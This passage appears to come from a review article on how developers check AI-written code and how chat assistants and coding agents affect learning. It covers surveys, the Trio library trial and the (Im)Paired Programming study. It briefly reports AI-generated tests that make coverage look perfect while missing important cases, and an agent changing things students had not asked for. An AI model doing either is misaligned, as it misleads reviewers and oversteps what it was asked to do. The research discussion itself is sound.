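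Similarity is also an imperfect measure of adoption, because people whose own solution already looked like ChatGPT's would score high without taking anything from it. This could hide an effect of expertise if experts copied less but more often arrived at the same solution themselves.

The result for comments may matter more for review. Li and colleagues suggest that experts treat comments as a sign of good code. If so, comments could also lead experts to accept faulty code. Kaufman and Murali found that people judged assertions less accurately when comments were incomplete. Li's experiment would need to include faulty solutions to show whether experts are less likely to be misled by comments.

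### What developers report about their checking

Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who vibe code: 54 with no programming training, 54 novices and 54 with professional or academic experience. About 45% of the experienced group said they always check AI-generated code before using it. The most common answer among novices was "often", and only the untrained group included people who said they never check.

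Non-developers were more likely than professionals to respond to an error by asking the AI again instead of debugging the code. Novices did not differ significantly from either group. Non-developers were also more likely than professionals or novices to give up on debugging because they could not understand the code. These answers concern how people respond to known errors, which is a different skill from noticing them.

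There is reason for some caution about the 45% figure. The three experience groups gave Fawzy and colleagues similar answers about testing or reviewing AI code carefully before using it, and about running it unchecked. "Checking" can mean anything from reading every line to running the program once. Also, of 96 people who classified their experience twice, about four weeks apart, a quarter chose a different group the second time.

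Developers' current weekly hours of coding without vibe coding were a better predictor of checking than their experience group. Each step up the scale of hours went with 15% higher odds of reporting more frequent checking. Experience group no longer had a significant effect when the statistical model included these hours and two measures of AI use.

Practice may well build the habit of checking, but this analysis can't establish that, because people who like working directly with code may both check more and write more by hand. Adjusting for hours spent coding without AI also removes much of what distinguishes professionals from non-developers, since roughly half of the professionals coded without AI for at least 11 hours a week and 46% of the non-developers never coded without it.

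A second survey, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026), covered 116 people in Bangladesh, most of them software engineers. Those with more years of programming experience reported reading AI-generated code more carefully, with a rank correlation of 0.27.

A rank correlation is 1 if ordering people by experience also orders them exactly by carefulness, and 0 if the two orders have no tendency to agree. At 0.27, the more experienced of two randomly chosen respondents would be the more careful reader about 59% of the time, ignoring ties, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Squaring the correlation shows that differences in experience account for about 7% of the variation in how carefully people ranked. With about 113 usable answers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.43. An employer who judged these developers by years of programming alone would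 therefore often be wrong about who reads carefully.

The single number also does not show an abrupt change at eight years of experience. Only 8 of the 72 respondents with up to seven years of experience said they thoroughly read every line before running the code, compared with 21 of the 41 with eight years or more. The share was about the same in every group below eight years, so the habit did not seem to grow steadily. Latif and colleagues had not predicted the jump before seeing it in their data, so another survey would have to confirm it.

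If the jump is real, several things could explain it. Senior developers may more often be responsible for code that reaches customers. They also learned to program before AI coding tools became common, which may matter more than their years of practice. People who review others' work for a living may also be more reluctant to admit that they skim.

Developers who said they read AI code carefully also reported less often accepting code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug (a correlation of −0.53), though nearly all respondents (99.1%) had done so at least once. The correlation is what we would expect if careful reading catches bugs, but both measures are self-reported, and people who consider themselves careful may also remember fewer mistakes.

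### Reports compared with observed behaviour

In the second part of the study that included the survey, Latif and colleagues watched 14 developers spend 45 to 60 minutes building a small web application with their own AI tools. Midway through, the researchers asked each developer to explain, fix or change part of it.

Three people who had written the critical code went straight to the right file. Two others had typed almost nothing but were just as fast, because their teams had given the agent written instructions that made it follow a familiar structure. Three could not find the critical code at all. The researchers conclude that understanding depended on what people had written, deliberately read or recognised from a shared convention, not on seniority.

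The claim that seniority was irrelevant looks too strong given the study's own list of participants. All three people who could not find the code were juniors, although only five of the 14 participants were. If seniority made no difference, all three would be juniors only about 3% of the time. This isn't a proper test, because the pattern emerged only after the sessions, but it does count against the claim.

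Experience may help partly because experienced developers are more likely to read the code. Two of the three juniors checked their work almost entirely by using the application and did not read the source. One of them supervised the agent well and interrupted it whenever it seemed to be on the wrong track, but later failed to find a minor bug in the program it had produced. Reading the code did not require much experience, though. The three participants who read every generated file before running anything were mid-level developers with two years of experience each.

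Latif and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Feng, Yun and Wang, in which junior developers accepted output that passed superficial checks. Senior developers kept changes small, constrained them with tests and verified them by hand. Small changes are easier to check, so some of the benefit of experience may come before there is any code to review.

Experienced developers still have lapses. One experienced survey respondent described skimming a change and merging it, relying on the AI's confident list of unusual cases the code supposedly handled instead of reviewing it carefully.

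### Reviewing whole pull requests

The people in these sessions were mostly checking code they had asked for. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people who review pull requests, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 written by AI. The researchers asked respondents how willing they would be to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed the project's automated tests, once for human-written changes and once for AI-generated ones. The table shows the share who were likely or very likely to accept.

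| Type of change | Human-written | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring meant to leave behaviour unchanged | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Restructuring produced the largest gap, which makes sense because a change can pass every test and still alter behaviour that no test covers. Few respondents would accept even a colleague's change to security-sensitive code without an explanation.

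Reviewers were more reluctant to accept AI changes, but this reluctance did not vary detectably with their years of code review experience. The correlation was 0.049 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.17), which rules out all but a weak relationship. Nearly half the sample had reviewed code for more than seven years, so there were plenty of experienced reviewers to compare with the rest.

This result concerns the gap between two answers, not overall caution. A senior reviewer who demands an explanation from everybody would show no gap. The result is therefore compatible with the Bangladeshi survey, since experienced developers could read all code more carefully without being especially suspicious of AI. The gaps may also be larger than the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI always came second and mentioned additional human explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore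 treat them as upper bounds on that effect.

Asking for an explanation can expose a mistake, but the survey couldn't test whether reluctant reviewers are good at finding mistakes, because it described hypothetical changes that contained none.

Respondents' accounts suggest that many now do more than scan generated code. Of the 200 who described a change in their habits, 125 mentioned more active checking, such as running the code themselves or examining edge cases. One used to glance over added tests but now gave them "maximum scrutiny", because an AI can produce tests that make coverage look perfect while missing important cases. This is much more careful than approving a batch of changes in two seconds, though the programmers in the videos were working on their own projects, where a missed error would mostly affect them.

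Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review. When there was a review, AI agents did much of it, and people often gave the agent instructions instead of evaluating the change themselves.

Experience seems to matter for people who submit agents' work. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (Asdaque, Haider and Malik, 2026) examined 22,953 pull requests from 1,719 people who used coding agents. Those from less experienced users received 4.5 times as many review comments, had a 31% lower acceptance rate and stayed open five times as long. Experienced users may have caught more errors before submitting, but they may also have given the agent better instructions, chosen more suitable tasks or been better known to the reviewers.

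A limited search of research papers posted since June 2025 found no controlled experiment in which senior and junior developers review whole agent-written pull requests. The closest match, *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), proposes an experiment that would give developers agent-generated changes in four forms: the edits alone, or the edits with the original prompt, a short rationale or the full record of the agent's session. The researchers intend to measure defects found, false positives, correct acceptance decisions and review time. Their outline does not mention comparing reviewers by experience, but they could do so if they recorded how long each participant had been reviewing code and recruited enough people at both ends of the range.

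## A randomized trial of learning a library with an AI assistant

Developers often have to learn a library on the job, and a reviewer who doesn't know a library can easily approve code that misuses it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether an AI assistant interferes with learning a library. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant. All of them then took a quiz about Trio without AI, and those who had worked with the assistant scored lower.

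Most studies of experience compare people who already differ in many ways, so other differences could explain their results. Shen and Tamkin assigned people to the two groups at random, which makes their main result better evidence of cause and effect. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Shen did the research in Anthropic's fellowship programme. The assistant in the trial ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

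### What the participants had to learn

Trio's *Tutorial* describes a library for programs that do several things at once, such as fetching many web pages. While one page is on its way, the program can work on another. This small program fetches two pages, with a two-second pause standing in for each download:

```python
import trio

async def fetch(page):
    await trio.sleep(2)
    print(page, "is ready")

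async def main():
    async with trio.open_nursery() as nursery:
        nursery.start_soon(fetch, "page 1")
        nursery.start_soon(fetch, "page 2")
    print("all done")

trio.run(main)
```

`async` marks a function that can pause, and `await` runs such a function and waits for it to finish. A nursery keeps track of functions that run side by side. `start_soon` starts a function and returns immediately, so the second download doesn't wait for the first. The program cannot leave the nursery until both downloads have finished, so it prints "all done" after about two seconds, not four.

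Shen and Tamkin published only a few sample questions from their quiz, but they list the concepts it covered. One was how to debug a function call that nobody awaited. An equivalent question would be what is wrong with this version of `fetch`:

```python
async def fetch(page):
    trio.sleep(2)
    print(page, "is ready")
```

Without `await`, the program no longer waits. The second line only creates a coroutine, an object that represents the pause, and the program immediately reports both pages ready. Python prints a warning that the coroutine was never awaited, but doesn't stop with an error, and some versions print the warning late. Trio's creator wrote on Python's bug tracker that most people will forget an `await` sooner or later.

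The faulty line reads naturally, so a reviewer who reads carefully but doesn't know the rule could easily approve it. Another common mistake is to write `nursery.start_soon(fetch("page 1"))`, which calls `fetch` too early and passes Trio a coroutine instead of a function. Trio can detect this one and stops with an error message.

The first task in the experiment was to write a timer that prints a line every second while other functions run. The second was to retrieve records and handle any that were missing. The instructions briefly explained the ideas each task required and gave examples.

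### Four pilots and the final design

Shen and Tamkin had trouble finding people who would work without AI. In their first pilot, with 39 people from a crowdworking platform, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway, for example by copying the instructions into an AI tool and pasting back the result. A second pilot, with 107 people, gave stricter warnings, but about a quarter still used AI. Such cheating makes the two groups more alike, so it would tend to hide a real difference between them. The researchers then moved to another platform that allowed screen recording, and the recordings from the next two pilots showed no forbidden use.

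In the third pilot, with 20 people, participants scrolled back and forth through the quiz and worked out answers from the code in other questions, so the researchers spread the questions over several pages. They also cut the number of tasks from five to two, because with five, people who had AI might have finished more tasks in the time and met more of Trio's concepts.

In the fourth pilot, also with 20 people, 90% of the AI group finished both tasks, compared with 60% of the group without AI. In the recordings, people without AI struggled with ordinary Python unrelated to Trio, such as formatting text, so the researchers added hints about these Python basics for the main experiment.

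Participants in the main experiment first did a short warm-up without AI. During the Trio tasks, the AI group had an assistant that had access to their code and would write a complete, correct solution to either task on request. The other group had the instructions and web search. Everyone knew that a quiz would follow, but the researchers told them to finish the tasks as fast as they could and paid each of them $150 regardless of how well they did.

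The quiz had 14 questions worth a total of 27 points, and participants had 25 minutes to complete it. It tested understanding of concepts, code reading and debugging. Participants did not have to write code, because the researchers did not want small syntax errors to affect the scores. The researchers registered the marking scheme before the experiment began, so they could not adjust it to suit the results.

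### How much lower the AI group scored

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average out of 27, a gap of 15.4 percentage points. The paper reports the gap as 17%, but 15 percentage points is the better figure. Anthropic's summary gives average scores of 50% and 67%, but the description of its results chart puts the higher score at about 65%, which is consistent with a gap of 4.15 points. The 17% isn't a relative difference either, since 4.15 points is about 24% of the higher score. A revised version of the paper came out on 1 February 2026, but the only changes Shen and Tamkin list are corrections to the table of participants and to a link, so the discrepancy remains.

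The paper also expresses the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. (It is not the same measure as d', a reviewer's sensitivity.) Here,

$$d = \frac{4.15}{s} = 0.738$$

so the standard deviation s was about 5.6 points. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person without AI would beat a randomly chosen person with AI about 70% of the time. A gap this large would be unlikely if the assistant made no difference (p = 0.010).

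The size of the loss is much less certain than its existence. The 95% confidence interval calculated from the published figures is about 1 to 7 points, or 4 to 27 percentage points. The blog post *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* objects that a loss of 17% is too large to be consistent with everyday experience, but the experiment is compatible with a much smaller loss.

The two groups were also not perfectly matched. Before the experiment, participants answered five questions about asynchronous programming, the style Trio uses. Six people in the group without AI got all five right, compared with three in the AI group. Adjusting for the time people took on the warm-up exercise barely changed the result (d = 0.725, p = 0.016), but the paper reports no adjustment for these questions, which seem more relevant. Small imbalances like this occur by chance in most experiments of 52 people.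 This one could account for some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

The same blog post argues that the comparison was unfair because the assistant could supply routine syntax, while the group without AI apparently had no code completion, a standard feature of programming software that suggests how to finish a line. The post says the experiment therefore compared having tools with having none, and put the group without AI under more stress. This is a good reason to distrust the comparison of completion times. It is a weaker objection to the quiz result, because poor tools and stress would be more likely to lower that group's scores, yet it scored higher. However, the experiment compared two whole ways of working, so it cannot show which feature of the assistant caused the AI group's lower scores.

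### Experienced programmers learning something new

Most participants had years of programming experience, though they were new to Trio. According to the paper's table, 29 of the 52 had coded for at least seven years, 19 for four to six, and only 4 for one to three. Most worked as professional or freelance developers, and about three quarters had used asyncio, a better-known Python library for the same kind of program. InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, called them "52 junior engineers", and Anthropic's summary calls them "mostly junior". Those descriptions suggest less experience than the table shows, although someone can write code for seven years and still hold a junior job.

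The trial's participants already understood loops and functions and could read error messages. They lacked only knowledge of a particular library, as even very experienced developers do when they start using an unfamiliar tool. The trial is therefore only indirect evidence about people who learn to program with AI.

The group without AI had the higher average score at all three levels of experience, so experience did not clearly protect participants from learning less with AI. The paper doesn't test whether the size of the gap depended on experience. Graham Lee, in sicpers.info's *Opinionated Read*, points out that the least experienced participants finished much faster with AI and did not score significantly lower, and suggests that they gained speed without learning less. But that subgroup contained only four people, two with AI and two without, so almost no difference in their scores would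 have been significant.

### Whether the assistant saved time

The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the group without AI about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). The averages probably understate how much AI helped, because the 35-minute limit cut off four of the 26 people without AI before they finished the second task. Everyone with AI finished it in time.

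Some participants spent so long writing to the assistant that they used up the time it might have saved them. A few sent as many as 15 messages or spent up to 11 minutes in total writing them. Others lost time retyping the assistant's code. Of the 26 people with AI, 9 pasted its code, 9 retyped it, 4 did some of each, and 4 mostly wrote their own. Those who pasted were the fastest, and those who retyped took about as long as people without AI.

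The software engineer Sean Goedecke calculates in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that the AI group was 25% faster if the people who retyped code are left out. He is right that few developers would copy code by hand at work, and a coding agent edits the files itself. But 25% is not a fair estimate of the time saved. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but the people who chose to retype code may have been slower or more cautious to begin with, and leaving them out removes such people from the AI group only.

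Goedecke also argues that people who learn less from each task might still learn more overall if AI lets them do more tasks. The trial's figures allow a rough check. If the quiz score measures how much someone learned, the AI group learned 77% as much per session (50/65). They would need to complete 30% more tasks to catch up, but taking 23 minutes per task instead of 25 would let them complete only about 9% more. People who had the assistant write everything took 19.5 minutes and scored 39%, so they would need to complete 67% more tasks but would complete only about 28% more.

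The ratio of scores used in this calculation may understate how much less people learn with AI, because they could probably answer some questions without having learned anything. A second task with the same library also repeats some of the first. On the other hand, AI may save much more time on longer tasks than it did in this experiment, which would strengthen Goedecke's point. He doesn't claim to know which effect is larger.

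### Debugging and code reading

Shen and Tamkin divided the quiz scores by question type and found that the gap between the two groups was widest on debugging and narrowest on code reading. They think this makes sense because both groups read plenty of code during the tasks, but the group without AI did more debugging.

Debugging is the closest of the three question types to what a reviewer does, and Anthropic's summary treats this result as a particular concern for companies that rely on people to check AI-written code. The evidence for it is weaker than for the overall gap. The researchers did not preregister this analysis, each type had only a few of the 14 questions, and the paper reports no separate significance tests. One participant without AI also ran out of time because the bug-finding questions were hard, so these scores may partly measure speed.

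*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* states in its abstract that AI use impairs conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging. The breakdown by skill does not fully support the claim about code reading. That gap was the smallest of the three, and without a margin of error it is impossible to tell whether it differed from zero.

Reading and debugging skills help reviewers find different defects. The beginners in Zi's experiment often could not work out what a few lines of ordinary Python would return, which is a failure of reading. Someone can read the faulty `fetch` function easily and still not notice that an `await` is missing. If AI assistance mainly affects debugging, developers who learned a library with an AI assistant might be able to explain a pull request but not recognise the mistakes typical of that library.

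### Whether fixing errors explains the difference

Shen and Tamkin suggest that the group without AI learned more because they made more mistakes and had to fix them. The researchers counted every error message in the screen recordings. The median participant got three error messages without AI and one with it. Ten people with AI finished both tasks without seeing an error, compared with two people without AI.

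Most errors in both groups were trivial, such as a misspelled name. But the group without AI encountered more errors that came from misunderstanding Trio, including the warning that a coroutine was never awaited and the error from passing Trio a coroutine instead of a function. Someone who has worked out what "never awaited" means has a clear advantage on a quiz question about it. In Oertel's experiment, five participants likewise believed that their own programming errors had taught them where to look for defects.

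The explanation fits the wide gap on debugging questions, but the researchers did not control how many errors people encountered, so something else could have caused both the errors and the higher scores. For example, people with AI may have read less. One participant in the AI group wrote, "I feel like I got lazy", and admitted to reading the introduction to Trio and its examples less closely than usual. Another wished they had taken the time to understand the assistant's explanations. Reading the instructions carefully could raise quiz scores whether or not people make mistakes.

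Time spent writing code is a less likely cause. The group without AI spent more time actively coding, but within each group, people who coded for longer tended to score lower. The researchers attribute this to more experienced programmers needing less time and knowing more to begin with. People who retyped the assistant's code also scored about the same as people who pasted it.

*Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* raises a good objection to the idea that errors alone produce learning. Four participants repeatedly asked the assistant to debug or check their code. According to the blog post, they met the most errors of anyone with AI and took the longest, yet had the lowest scores.

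The objection rules out the simple version of the explanation, in which encountering errors is enough. Shen and Tamkin emphasize resolving errors independently, and these four people had the assistant resolve theirs. Two other participants are harder to reconcile with their explanation. They had the assistant generate the code, then asked it questions about the result, and they scored 86%, well above the average without AI. Perhaps good explanations can replace trial and error, though two people are very little evidence.

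A direct test would give everyone the same assistant and plant bugs in its code for half of them to repair. Pădurean and colleagues built a platform that does this, but did not measure whether repairing the bugs improved students' skills.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Participants in the AI group varied widely around its average. Of the 25 people whose recordings were available, 21 asked the assistant to explain something and 16 had it generate code. Four asked only for code. Shen and Tamkin grouped the participants into six patterns by what they asked, how often they asked and how long they spent coding.

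| Pattern | What people did | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the assistant write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Conceptual questions | Asked only about concepts, wrote the code and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
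| Delegation | Had the assistant write everything and used the result | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Growing reliance | Began with a question or two, then had the assistant write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Debugging with AI | Repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| *Group without AI* | | 26 | about 65% | about 25 min |

The first three patterns together averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, and the last three averaged about 33%. According to Anthropic's summary, the analysis "does not draw a causal link" between the patterns and learning, so these averages don't establish that AI does no harm to people who ask for explanations or a great deal of harm to people who delegate.

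The main reason, given by Fan (2026) in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, is that the experiment assigned access to the assistant at random but let participants choose how to use it. Stronger or more motivated programmers may prefer conceptual questions and may also do better on any quiz. Suppose seven people already understand asynchronous programming well. They need only a few facts about Trio, so they ask about concepts, write the code themselves and score 65%. If the people who delegated the coding had to ask only conceptual questions instead, they might still score far below 65%.

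The four people in the growing reliance group started out much like those who asked conceptual questions but scored 30 percentage points lower. Shen and Tamkin's explanation is that, by delegating the second task, they may have missed what they would have learned from it. They may also have delegated it because they were already confused.

The groups are also tiny. Given the spread of scores in this experiment, the average of two people's scores has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and the average of four about 10. The order within the top three or the bottom three patterns therefore means little.

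The gap between the top and bottom halves looks far too large to be random variation, but it may be exaggerated. If scores followed a bell curve with the experiment's average spread, splitting people into halves by score alone would give a gap of about 33 points. Splitting them by their pattern of AI use gives about 37, so the patterns separated high scores from low ones about as sharply as the scores themselves could. Either the pattern of use almost determined how much people learned, or the researchers had the scores in mind when they drew the boundaries between patterns. The paper doesn't mention any step to keep the scores from influencing those boundaries.

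The pattern of debugging with AI raises a further doubt. Shen and Tamkin classified only nine messages in the entire experiment as debugging requests, a category that includes pasted error messages and requests to confirm that code was right. The four people with this pattern therefore averaged at most about two such messages each, although the paper describes them as sending 5 to 15 messages while repeatedly troubleshooting. People who made a larger share of debugging requests did score lower (correlation −0.41, p = 0.043), but that result depends on those same nine messages.

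Researchers can avoid the problem by randomly assigning how people use AI. Fan describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school math students. Compared with students who had no AI, those with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice work but scored 17% lower on a later exam. Those whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better on practice work, with no detectable loss on the exam. This experiment is better evidence that the kind of help matters than the six patterns are, but it covers only school mathematics and may have missed a small loss on the exam.

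### Whether the loss lasts

Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz straight after the tasks. In a post on sicpers.info, Lee asks how participants would have scored after four hours, a day or a week, and doubts that immediate recall shows anyone has learned a library. The gap might close if everybody soon forgets the details, or widen if people remember what they worked out themselves longer than what they read in an assistant's answer.

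The closest thing to a replication is *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026). Computer science students completed three small tasks in C with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search, then answered ten questions about the tasks from memory, once immediately and once 48 hours later. The analysis included 55 students, all of whom were taking or had recently taken their first programming course.

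| | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Recall immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code that students considered their own | 45% | 81% |

The immediate gap of 12 percentage points hardly changed over two days and is close to the 15-point gap in the Trio experiment. Three people marked each answer without knowing which group the student belonged to. The participants were near the start of their studies, so the experiment also extends the result to people who were actually learning to program.

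But some of the questions were about details of the students' own solutions, and people tend to remember code better if they wrote it, as Oertel's participants did. Poor memory for a particular program does not necessarily mean poor understanding of the language. Answering the questions once may also have helped both groups remember the answers two days later, which would make the scores look more stable.

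Other experiments have had conflicting results on whether AI harms learning. Bergh and colleagues cite an early one in which AI improved beginners' performance in Python and had no significant effect on what they retained, immediately or a week later. Outside programming, Fan describes an experiment by Barcaui with 120 people, in which those who could use a chatbot without restriction scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test after 45 days. But in a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, access to an AI assistant raised scores on later tests taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later.

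Contractor and Reyes found that students with AI spent less time drafting text and more time reading and searching for information, and enjoyed learning more. This may be why their result differs from the Trio trial's. Drafting may be the least instructive part of learning a subject and writing about it, whereas developers learning a library may learn most from writing the code and getting it to work.

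Learning to program takes years, and no experiment has randomly assigned people to learn with or without AI for that long. Observational data cover longer periods but are harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records more strongly suggested reliance on AI improved more slowly, but this did not hold for users on the rosters of two major contests that prohibit AI. Nobody observed AI use directly, and users losing interest in practice might both rely on AI more and improve less.

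### From the quiz to code review

Shen and Tamkin chose debugging, code reading and conceptual questions because they expected people to need these skills to supervise AI-written code. They did not test whether people who scored higher were better at supervising it. Nobody had to decide whether to accept a change, so the experiment provides no hit rate or false alarm rate.

The quiz plausibly relates to review, since knowing that every asynchronous call needs an `await` would help a reviewer notice a missing one. But a reviewer can also look up the rule, run the code and see the warning, or ask an AI to check it, and the quiz did not allow AI. People may therefore need to remember less of a library to review code than to take this quiz. They still need to know enough to suspect a problem, because a missing `await` leaves no visible sign in the code.

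The experiment also covered only one library and one kind of assistance. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to cause a greater loss than their chat assistant did, because agents leave people with less to do. They did not test this, but other researchers have since measured understanding after work with an agent, as in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026). The trial did not include a group with human help either, and a colleague who handed over finished code might have left people knowing just as little about Trio.

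A follow-up could test the link between quiz scores and code review with little extra work. After the Trio tasks, both groups would review the same set of short changes, some sound and some containing mistakes such as a missing `await`. They could run the code and consult the documentation. If the group that had learned with AI still showed lower sensitivity, the loss on the quiz would matter for review. If the two groups did equally well, that loss would mostly reflect facts that reviewers can look up.

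## Understanding and unaided work after using a coding agent

The Trio trial tested people on a library after they had worked with a chat assistant. People who use a coding agent also need to understand the program it has written, because they may have to correct or extend it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, published in July 2026, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had 54 computer science students build a small web game, then tested how well the students understood their own code and whether they could extend it without an agent.

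### One assignment, two AI tools

The students had up to 50 minutes to program a variant of tic-tac-toe. Two players share a five-by-five board, each places two symbols per turn, and the first to fill a row or column wins. The page had to be centred and show whose turn it was. The students worked in an HTML file for the page's structure, a CSS file for its appearance and a JavaScript file for the rules of the game. They had been programming for more than five years on average.

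The researchers randomly gave half of the students an agent that edited the files directly and summarised its changes, which the students could accept or reject. The other half had a chatbot that could not see their code. It answered syntax questions with at most a few generic lines and refused to write parts of the game. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

The experiment compared two AI tools and had no group without AI, because Balepur and colleagues expected that students told to avoid AI would use it anyway, as many people did in the early pilots of the Trio trial. Their chatbot was also much more restricted than an ordinary chat assistant, which would have written the whole game on request. In effect, they compared students who had code written for them with students who mostly wrote it by hand. They could not test whether the chatbot helped or harmed understanding.

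### What students understood about their own code

The agent group finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Another model, GPT-5.2, then wrote 12 questions about each student's own program. The students did not know about the questions in advance and could see only the snippets included in them.

| Question | Correct with the agent | Correct with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these functions, page elements and style rules are in your code? | 70.1% | 79.3% |
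| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59.3% | 96.0% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63.0% | 86.0% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74.1% | 75.0% |

Averaging the four rows gives about 67% for the agent group and 84% for the chatbot group. The overall difference was more than 0.8 standard deviations (p < 0.002).

Much of the difference came from the snippet recognition task. Students who had used the agent scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they could barely tell their own code from an imitation. This task partly measures who typed the code. In Oertel's experiment too, people remembered much more of what they had written themselves. Reviewers don't need to recognise code as their own, so the last two rows matter more for review. The averages for those rows alone are about 69% and 80%.

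One of the questions about purpose was about the function that draws the board. The right answer was that it makes the displayed board match the stored game state, and one wrong answer was that it sets up a blank board. A reviewer who confuses the two could easily approve a change that puts code in the wrong place.

The questions about changes come closest to code review. In one of them, the page has an element whose `id` is `status`, and the JavaScript finds it with `document.getElementById("status")`. The student had to predict what would happen if the `id` became `game-status` and nothing else changed. The status text would never update, because the JavaScript looks up an `id` that no longer exists. An agent could make this mistake by renaming something in one file without updating another file that refers to it.

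On these questions, the two groups did equally well. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the website behaves. The second explanation seems more likely, because the chatbot group got only 75% right, its lowest score on any of the four kinds of question. The result is imprecise, though. The agent group's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 18 percentage points lower than the chatbot group's to 16 points higher.

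### Extending the game without the agent

In the last task, the students had 20 minutes to add a new way of winning (holding all four corners), colour the two players' symbols and add a reset button. Everyone used the restricted chatbot instead of an agent, so they still had some help from AI. Only 16% had expected to be asked to extend their code.

After controlling for knowledge of web programming, the agent group met 3.8 percentage points more of the new requirements than the chatbot group (95% confidence interval: 16 points fewer to 24 points more). The agent group understood their code less well but were not detectably worse at extending it, even though the chatbot group had practiced with the chatbot and the agent group got only a five-minute warm-up.

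Balepur and colleagues explain this as two effects that cancel out. The agent left students with more complete code to build on, but they understood it less. A statistical model splits the difference, in percentage points, as follows:

$$\underbrace{17.7}_{\text{better starting code}} \; - \; \underbrace{20.4}_{\text{weaker comprehension}} \; + \; \underbrace{6.5}_{\text{everything else}} \; = \; 3.8$$

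The explanation is plausible, but it needs more assumptions than the overall comparison does, because the researchers randomly assigned the tools and not how well students understood their code. A motivated student may both answer more questions correctly and extend the game better, which would make understanding the code look more useful than it is.

They also report that the agent group's small advantage reverses when they control for the accuracy of the first version. This is weak evidence of harm. Suppose a student with the agent and a student with the chatbot both met 90% of the original requirements. The second student did it mostly by hand and is probably the better programmer, so we should expect her to extend the game better even if the agent did no harm. For a similar reason, Bergh and Vassar decided not to adjust their results for time spent on the tasks, which the AI tool had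 itself changed.

### Pasted prompts and accepted edits

Behaviour varied within the agent group. For each behaviour, the table shows the average comprehension score of the students who did it at least once, and their average score on a web programming quiz they took at the start.

| Behaviour with the agent | Students | Comprehension | Initial quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the requirements into a prompt | 25 | 65.4% | 66.8% |
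| Put the requirements into code terms | 9 | 74.3% | 68.4% |
| Asked for an explanation of the code | 6 | 63.5% | 69.2% |
| Asked for a problem to be fixed | 5 | 69.2% | 66.2% |
| Let edits through by sending another prompt | 6 | 61.5% | 60.3% |
| Accepted all edits at once | 20 | 66.4% | 66.9% |
| Accepted edits file by file | 7 | 77.7% | 71.4% |
| Rejected edits or changed them by hand | 15 | 66.1% | 68.2% |

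The paper says that students who copied the requirements had the lowest comprehension of the four prompting groups, but its figures show lower comprehension among those who asked for explanations. Copying was also nearly universal, making up 79% of all prompts, so the average for copiers is close to the average for everyone with the agent. Comparing how much of each student's activity was of each kind is more informative. After controlling for initial quiz scores, students who copied a larger share of their prompts, or accepted a larger share of edits automatically, tended to understand less. The paper gives no margins of error for these estimates.

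The seven students who accepted edits file by file had the highest comprehension, but they also knew the most about web programming to begin with. Even they scored below the chatbot group's average. The six students who asked for explanations scored low, which is surprising because people who did the same in the Trio trial did well. Neither result is reliable, because both groups were so small. Students may also ask for an explanation because they are already confused.

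Students' scores on the initial quiz strongly predicted their comprehension in both groups. The scores did not predict the quality of the games students made with the agent, because nearly all of those students did well. A teacher or employer who saw only the finished games would have had trouble telling the stronger programmers from the weaker ones. Unlike most of the studies of experience, this one measured proficiency with a test rather than by years of experience or a self-rating.

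### Why students still preferred the agent

Students with the agent rated their own understanding lower, and across both groups these ratings matched the measured scores fairly well. They knew they understood less but still preferred the agent. Even students in the chatbot group rated the agent 3.9 out of 5 as a tool for future work, compared with 2.7 for the chatbot and 1.9 for no AI. That group gave its highest rating, 4.1, to being able to switch between the agent and the chatbot.

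Their reasons were mostly speed and ease. One student wrote, "I didn't have to think at all." Others saw no need to review changes when they could look at the working page. One rarely reviewed anything despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run", and another asked what the point was of learning it all when AI could build the website. Students also complained, for example that the agent changed things they had not asked it to change.

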